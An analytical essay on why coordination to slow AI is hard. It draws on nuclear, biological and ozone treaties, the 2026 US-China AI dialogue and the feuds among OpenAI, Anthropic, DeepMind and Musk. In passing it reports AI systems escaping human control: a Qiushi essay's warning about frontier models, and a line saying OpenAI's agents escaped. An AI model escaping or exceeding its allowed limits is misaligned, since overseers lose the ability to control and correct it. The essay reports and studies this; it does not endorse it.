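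The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2025. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since the United States also protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Inspections also failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, although inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared. Inspectors later gained wider powers, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

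The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the leak until 1992.

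The Soviets cheated partly because their officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. For nearly two decades he had lacked the confidence in the other side that an assurance game requires. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but without them even a well-meaning Soviet leader would have struggled to find out that the United States had kept its word.

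The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

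The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They could detect this by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, even though countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

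### What made agreement easier

Few producers, good substitutes, visible harm and objects that inspectors can count all make a treaty easier. AI has some of these advantages:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | INF Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few producers** | Yes | No | Yes, two states | Yes, a few chemical companies | Yes, for now |
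| **Substitutes** | Partly: nuclear power and allies' protection | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes, other nuclear missiles | Yes, other chemicals | Partly: existing models |
| **Visible harm** | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Little | Yes, as for all nuclear weapons | Some, from the ozone hole | Small incidents so far |
| **Checkable objects** | Mostly | No | Yes | Gases in the air | Chips, but not ideas |

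AI falls between missiles and biological weapons on the first and last features. Inspectors can count chips roughly as they counted missiles. Research on better training methods is more like biological weapons research, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building and most of it has peaceful uses. As methods improve and training takes fewer chips, AI becomes more like biological weapons, where the Soviet Union cheated on the ban for two decades.

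The evidence on visible harm is more encouraging, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 on the strength of a well-supported theory and early signs of damage. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 but had not yet established its cause. Supporters of an AI treaty can offer something similar, though their theory is much less settled because nobody can yet measure how likely a superintelligence is to disobey, as chemists could measure how CFCs break down ozone.

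Cost matters at least as much as any of these features. A US government estimate from the time put the American cost of the Montreal Protocol at about $21 billion. The benefits to the United States, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, were about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if it acted alone. On those figures, the United States should have cut its CFCs whatever other countries did, as in the game where restraint is always better. Countries that would have gained less had other reasons to join, including a ban on trading CFCs with non-members and, from 1990, a fund for poorer countries.

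The arms treaties also required little sacrifice, at least from the strongest states. The INF Treaty removed only about 4% of the superpowers' nuclear warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

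The two leading states would have to give up much more under a treaty to slow AI. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). None of the four treaties limited anything its strongest members valued so highly. On the other hand, AI might turn on the country that builds it, which countries did not expect of their own missiles or germ weapons.

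### Reagan and Gorbachev

The INF Treaty is the usual example of leaders changing the result of a negotiation. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap the intermediate-range missiles it aimed at Europe and the United States would cancel the ones it planned to station there. Many people thought he had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. Moscow refused it, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983.

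After three Soviet leaders had died in 28 months, the Politburo, the party's top committee, chose Gorbachev as leader in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Four months later, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to those defences as a condition of a deal on missiles in Europe. He also accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had dismissed as spying, and agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846.

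Reagan hated nuclear weapons more than most of his advisers did, and he had attacked the Soviet Union so fiercely that few Americans could call him soft on it. Prominent conservatives objected to the treaty, but the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. A president with a milder reputation might have had more trouble getting it approved.

The political scientist Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that Gorbachev's own ideas and choices were decisive. Other candidates for the leadership, such as Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, had shown little sign of wanting such a change.

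Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth dispute this kind of explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They point out that the Soviet economy was falling behind while the country spent a far larger share of its income on defence than the United States did. They argue that almost any leader would have come under strong pressure to cut that spending, and that Gorbachev's new ideas appealed to his colleagues because the old policy had become so expensive.

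Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more credit to American and Soviet scientists who worked together. In 1986, for example, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site to detect explosions. Such projects gave Gorbachev workable proposals and made foreign monitors less shocking to Soviet officials. A leader who wants an agreement can reach one much faster if experts have already worked out how to verify it.

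Economic decline is a good explanation for why Moscow wanted to spend less, but a weaker one for the treaty's timing and form. The Soviet economy had been weakening since the 1970s, yet Gorbachev's three predecessors all refused the zero option. A different leader could also have saved money without letting American inspectors live beside a Soviet factory. So Gorbachev probably brought the treaty forward by years, though he could do so partly because the talks, the American offer and the American missiles were already in place when he took office.

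Individuals also mattered in the other cases, though less dramatically. Nixon's 1969 decision helped clear the way for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1987 Reagan approved a strong American position on ozone over the objections of some of his own officials. But neither decision required the United States to give up much, which made it easier for one person to decide.

### The United States and China in 2026

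The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and held no more under President Biden. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and large purchases of farm goods, but does not mention AI. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the US and China had nonetheless agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, are more cautious, describing an idea that was discussed in May but that the leaders did not formalise.

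Relations were tense when officials took up the idea again. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

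China's commerce ministry called that meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks are therefore run by economic officials who also negotiate tariffs. This gives the two sides regular meetings and concessions to trade, but a tariff dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

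Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments announced the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
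| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American version does not refer only to systems smarter than humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese government, however, kept writing "AI". The name itself does not matter, but the two governments will need to be more careful about defining an incident than they were about the name. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

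*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the China-US dialogue on AI in November. The two sides should agree on grades of risk, starting with what counts as a major risk. They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what consequences a government should face for failing to report. They should also bring more countries into the discussion. China's foreign ministry took a similar line on this last point, insisting that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

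On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. This summary comes from Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which is based on the Treasury's release of the speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

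A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. There is also no public sign yet that the channel works.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for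 closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account supports this.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting as the exchange. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of officials. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

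Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a meeting in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

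### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials now talk about losing control of AI in ways that would have been unusual a few years ago. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also wanted the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide.

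In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself extremely fast, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

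The essay is evidence against the common assumption that Beijing regards loss of control as an American worry. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. A promise to restrain Chinese developers or an offer to admit inspectors would be much stronger evidence, but Chinese leaders have publicly made neither.

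### From warnings to limits

Exchanging warnings is much easier than limiting development. A government that warns its rival about an escaped AI system gives up some secrecy and perhaps some pride, but its companies can keep building. Accepting a limit means giving up capabilities and having to trust or inspect a rival that may not do the same.

After a frightening event, states have often agreed quickly on how to warn each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents entered into force six months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. The treaties that set limits took six to eleven years.

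Some analysts expect the AI channel to lead to more. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it would be the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun thinks it requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, called the September meeting a success because the talks would continue. He expected substance "only after mutual trust is built", and thought later meetings could take up harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation.

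Governments must define a "serious" incident before they can report one, and a treaty would need much the same definition to say when developers have to stop. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda makes this argument, and adds that reports would create a record of cases that both sides could use to learn how the risks develop. Abiri's article in Caixin suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would still not limit how capable systems could become, but they would place duties on companies as well as governments.

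Other analysts doubt that the competition will allow that much cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two sides could easily set up an alert system but asked whether they would use it. He expects it to have little effect on the competition and notes that the plan doesn't include the companies that build AI.

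Cold War history supports the optimists less than it first seems to. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. But they had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s and missile limits since 1969. The agreements on warnings probably came first because they were easier to reach, so they don't show that such agreements lead to limits when the two sides aren't already negotiating limits. The United States and China have announced no such negotiations on AI.

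The record between the United States and China is worse. They agreed to set up a presidential hotline in 1998, but when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake the next year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Since 1998 the two countries have not agreed to any bilateral treaty limiting a major weapon.

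Some of the reasons Americans give for talking could also make China wary. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat, argued in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI, what its vulnerabilities are and how to "exploit" them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington to keep the talks going, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it may make them more careful about what they reveal.

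Governments are most tempted to hide an accident when reporting it would reveal something else they want to keep secret. Soviet officials lied about Sverdlovsk because the truth would have exposed a banned weapons programme. If a military AI project lost control of a system, its government would have a similar reason to keep quiet, just when a warning would be most useful. The two governments could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance to report any escaped system, whoever built it, and not to treat a report as an admission of hostile intent. They would be committing to more than an exchange of views, but to much less than a limit on what they build.

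## Whether the difficulty is built into the problem or due to people and circumstances

Companies and governments have found it hard to coordinate on AI so far, but we can't tell from that alone whether the difficulty will last. New leaders and new laws won't remove it if it comes from the technology, whereas aלquarrel between two executives could end next year.

### Worlds that need no difficult agreement

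It is easy to describe several possible worlds in which dangerous AI doesn't require difficult coordination. Any one of them is enough to refute the view that the difficulty is inherent, in the sense that dangerous AI always requires such coordination.

A lone AI developer has nobody to coordinate with and can take as long as it likes on safety. Similarly, when the United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, preventing a nuclear exchange required no agreement. A lone developer could still cause a disaster through carelessness, but an agreement with rivals could not prevent that.

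If safety cost almost nothing, developers would have little need for a treaty, even if there were many of them. Builders don't need a treaty against unsafe bridges, because nobody wants to pay for a bridge that collapses. If safety were expensive but defence were very strong, other systems would shut down any AI that escaped before it did much harm, so careless developers would mostly hurt themselves.

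Rivals who all believe that racing would probably kill them may not need a difficult agreement. Restraint may be each rival's best choice whatever the others do. If it is best only when the others hold back too, the rivals have to coordinate, but they all want the same result.

A defender of the slogan can reply that we don't live in any of these worlds. That is a reasonable reply, but it turns a claim about dangerous AI in general into a claim about AI under certain conditions. Stated exactly, keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low requires coordination between countries if all of these are true:

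- Left to themselves, one or more developers would build dangerous AI without making it safe.
- The rest of the world could not reliably contain the result.
- No single government could stop every developer that would do this.

The coordination is hard if, in addition, someone whose consent is needed would rather race than hold back with the others, or can't be confident enough that the others are holding back.

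This conditional claim is hard to deny, but its conditions can change over time. The first two could stop holding if careful developers had a longer lead, which would give them time to finish the safety work and build defences before a careless rival caught up. The third could stop holding if a government controlled the whole supply of chips.

### Technology, structure and people

Some causes of failure come from the technology itself. A misaligned system could harm people who had no part in building it, developers can copy one another's methods, and nobody has a reliable way to measure alignment. These problems would remain under different executives, laws and governments. They may not be permanent, though, since researchers might invent a reliable test of alignment.

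The structural causes include competition between several well-funded companies, investors who expect growth, antitrust law, and the rivalry between the United States and China. Those due to particular people and circumstances include feuds between executives.

We can separate structural causes from idiosyncratic ones by asking whether the result would change if different people had the same jobs, with the same investors, competitors and laws. If almost anyone in the job would have refused to pause, the cause is structural. If some would have paused and others wouldn't, it matters who has the job.

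The answer depends on who the replacements would be. A randomly chosen citizen put in charge of a frontier developer might well pause development, and the investors would soon try to replace that person. Realistically, boards and investors would fill the job, and they choose people who want to build AI quickly. If all such people behave alike, we can't tell whether the pressures of the job or the selection process made them do so. The test also works badly for people who created their own posts, such as Musk, without whom xAI would not exist.

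Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis was becoming the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the CEO title and reports to Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai. Google still discussed safety standards with its rivals and signed the White House accord in September, so the change made no obvious difference to how much it cooperated.

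This is a weak test, because Kavukcuoglu was already DeepMind's chief technology officer, Hassabis remained influential, and nobody knows what he would have done in September. But it does show that an executive can offer only limited personal support for a pause, because the executive may not stay in charge. In January Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, but by August he no longer ran the laboratory.

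### Could a few people arrange a pause?

In April 2026 Grace asked what the difficulty of coordination actually consists of. People usually answer in the abstract, citing geopolitics, arms races and game theory. But Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, four of the people who supposedly can't resist the race, all say that AI poses a huge danger. Grace grants that an average person would face obstacles, but describes these four as extremely rich, powerful and clever. By Grace's account, they include a world team champion at Diplomacy (a board game about making and breaking alliances), a man famous for completing complex projects with unusual efficiency, and one of the most gifted social manoeuvrers in the world.

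Suppose they talked and all decided they wanted to pause. Grace asks whether anyone really believes the pause wouldn't happen, or that they couldn't win over the other people they needed or work out how to verify and enforce it.

One of those other people is the leader of China, and Grace asks what exactly the problem is there. Perhaps none of the executives has his phone number, or he won't talk to them. Perhaps no argument or incentive could move him, or he is determined to build AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or they have nothing he wants. The executives could find out which of these is true, if any, but her impression is that they aren't bringing "their A game" to the problem.

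Grace's argument is a series of questions, and the first assumes that the four want a joint pause. If they wanted one, tried hard and failed, their failure would show that the obstacles are real. If they have hardly tried, the more likely explanation is that they don't want one very much. They might then be in deadlock, where no amount of skill at coordination would help.

Amodei had said in January, in a conversation with Hassabis at Davos, that people could address the risk "if we all work together", according to the World Economic Forum. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, told him that he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*). This explanation is structural and would apply to anyone in his post. But it doesn't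 answer Grace's question about China, because it assumes that Beijing would refuse.

Readers of Grace's post suggested several other answers:

| Reply | What it means | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrowed power** | The executives keep their power only while their companies make progress in AI | Structural |
| **Selection for ambition** | People who would gladly slow down rarely get these posts | Structural |
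| **Insincere beliefs** | They talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful | Idiosyncratic, though investors may reward such talk |
| **Confused beliefs** | They have not thought through what their own warnings imply | Idiosyncratic |
| **Overconfidence** | Each overestimates the chance of winning, as leaders often do before wars | Mostly structural, since likely successors would share it |
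| **Distrust** | Musk has already made one deal with Altman and regrets it | Idiosyncratic |
| **Limited control** | A company may carry on whatever its chief executive wants | Structural |

The evidence is strongest for borrowed power and limited control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which had full legal control of the company, fired Altman for being "not consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was returning and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those directors, later testified that executives had told the board the company would be destroyed without Altman. Another director, Helen Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The dispute was about Altman's honesty, not a pause, but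 a board that ordered a long pause would have faced the same employees and investors.

Borrowed power explains less about Musk, who owns much of what he runs but still needs investors who expect growth. It explains least about Xi Jinping, whose position depends on much besides AI. If so, he may be freer to stop than any of the Americans.

Private emails are some evidence against the charge of insincerity. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of them public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk in early 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He was not writing to impress investors. But in the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so the founders already knew that concern about safety was useful to them, though they could still have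 been sincere about it.

Ambition can also make a race attractive to someone who fully understands the risk. Suppose that two companies can share the future equally or race, and that racing gives each a 49% chance of getting everything and a 2% chance that both are destroyed. If half the future is worth half as much as all of it, sharing is slightly better, at 0.50 against 0.49. If an executive values half at only a quarter of the whole, racing is almost twice as good as sharing.

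### How distrust created new rivals

In 2015 the founders of OpenAI thought one developer might end up leading AI. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A single developer would have had no need to coordinate with rivals, but the founders didn't trust Google to be that developer.

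Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* traces this suspicion through the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". Fortune reported that the battle to recruit Sutskever was a big reason Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page were no longer friends.

OpenAI's founders planned to be different. In an email OpenAI has published, Altman proposed that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2015, Brockman hoped to join the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Less than three weeks later, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to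 $200,000 a year.

The competition soon became too expensive for a charity. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, while Alphabet's profit was around $20 billion. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that it might be another reason to change course.

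OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a business, and fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control, though he said his control would change quickly. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to fear one under Hassabis and then create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. In the same email, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough.

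Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering without billions of dollars a year, and that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis", according to the version in The Tech Emails Files. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It said it hadn't been able to raise enough as a nonprofit.

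OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise that could have ended a race. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a project met those conditions, and it had been founded because its founders didn't think Google did. Such a promise is unlikely to stop a race between companies that don't trust each other.

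Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led much of its research. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, based on interviews with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how he came to leave. In 2017 an adviser he had hired proposed that OpenAI coordinate among AI companies, and then between them and the US government. The goal was something like an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling artificial general intelligence to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

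Other disputes were more ordinary. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, kept Brockman off the project that produced its language models. Amodei felt Altman played down his contributions, and was angry when Altman and Brockman didn't tell him about a meeting with Barack Obama. Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucracy to get her way. In late 2020 Dario Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and didn't have to work with Brockman. Weeks later the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others left, and they founded Anthropic.

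Amodei emphasizes trust. According to The Decoder, he said he left OpenAI because he no longer believed its leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026 he asked "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them, and said the market and public opinion would decide between the two companies (Business Today, 2026). In the same interview, he stressed that cooperation on AI needs trustworthy actors, according to a summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This is one side's version, and the disputes over credit and power suggest safety wasn't the only reason for the split.

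No court has settled who was right in the older quarrel either. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI and Altman. It found only that he had sued too late (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) and never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding mission (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Weeks after Grace asked why her four people didn't simply arrange a pause, two of them were opponents in this trial.

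With different founders, there would probably still be several frontier developers today, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory by 2015 and a technology this valuable would have attracted Chinese companies in any case. But there would perhaps be fewer American developers, and the developers' leaders might not have spent years fighting each other. OpenAI might not exist if Musk had trusted Hassabis and Page, and Anthropic might not exist if Altman and Brockman had got on with the Amodeis.

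The pattern has continued with different people. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reports that Dean wanted freedom to make decisions that weren't purely in a company's financial interest, and that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop.

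A well-known AI researcher who distrusts an employer can raise money to found a competitor. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, could not have raised money for a rival project. Each dispute may be particular to the people involved, but the availability of capital to start new AI companies is structural. The founders usually hope to add a more responsible developer, but they also add another party to any future agreement, and in most race models an additional competitor makes the race more dangerous.

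Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. The other directors were far more supportive than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. The merger would have reduced the number of rivals by putting two of today's leading developers under one management. Whether the board considered it depended on who its members were that weekend.

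### What would help with each kind of failure

Mediation can help when the obstacle is a personal feud, because two executives who won't speak to each other can still negotiate through someone they both trust. Altman and Amodei do have a feud. When the Indian prime minister and technology executives joined hands at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman and Amodei only touched elbows. Amodei has compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

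But seven months after New Delhi, Altman promptly backed Amodei's call for pacing, and their companies' lawyers had already got as far as contracts for testing each other's models. The two men's dislike of each other may have made this cooperation slower and more awkward, but didn't prevent it. The remaining obstacles, such as liability and antitrust law, would exist even if the two men got along.

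A change of leader can matter a great deal, as Gorbachev's case suggests. It helps most when the new leader has the authority to act and a workable agreement is possible. At a company whose employees and investors want to keep racing, a new chief executive who tried to stop might not last long. Even removing a leader can be hard. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

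One reader of Grace's post thought that the people in charge would agree to pause only once they were afraid. A frightening accident can change the minds of everyone involved at once, including likely successors, so it can work where replacing one person would not. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped. But people get used to accidents that do little damage, and competitors can blame an accident on the company's carelessness. Nobody can responsibly count on such an accident, but governments can draft an agreement in case one happens.

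Structural failures of coordination need law or verification. Both reduce the need for trust, whether the distrust comes from rivalry between states or from a broken promise in 2018, so they also help with many personal failures. Mediation, by contrast, does not relieve pressure from investors who expect growth. When it is unclear why coordination is failing, structural remedies are usually the better place to start.

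A weakness of structural remedies is that particular people have to adopt them. At least until a remedy passes, it can depend on who happens to be in office. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow the AI industry down, according to Fortune. A president with other views might have asked Congress for a law instead.

### When any one person can refuse

Grace's four people and the leader of China aren't the only ones whose consent may matter. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Trump can veto a law. With Pichai in Hassabis's place, that makes seven. Suppose, with an invented number, that each is 80% likely to agree to a pause and that they decide independently. The chance that all seven agree is

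0.8⁷ = 21%

If a pause needs the consent of seven people, and each is independently 95% likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is only 70%. So the pause will often fail even if each person is quite willing. People will blame whoever refused, and they will be partly right, since someone else in that post might have agreed. But if each person is 80% likely to agree, more than half of the failures involve at least two refusals, and replacing one person would not be enough to prevent those. The need for seven consents is therefore a structural cause of failure, even when each refusal has a purely personal explanation.

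The 21% figure is too pessimistic if the seven people's decisions depend on one another. In an assurance game, one credible promise to pause makes the next one more likely. If all seven always agreed or refused together, the chance would be 80%, so the true figure may lie between 21% and 80%. Reliable verification would raise it, because each person could then decide based on what the others were doing. A refusal also wouldn't necessarily block the pause, since the others could stop for a while without a company that was far behind.

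Changing the rules can help more than changing the people involved. If Congress and the president passed a law binding all the American developers, the five executives would lose their vetoes. Counting Congress as one party, only three parties would have to agree. If each were 80% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would do so would rise from 21% to 51%, even though none had become more willing.

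A problem is structurally hard when any one of several people can block a solution, but it isn't hard by nature, because laws can reduce the number of people who can do so. However, neither American law nor a new set of American executives could remove China's ability to block a solution.
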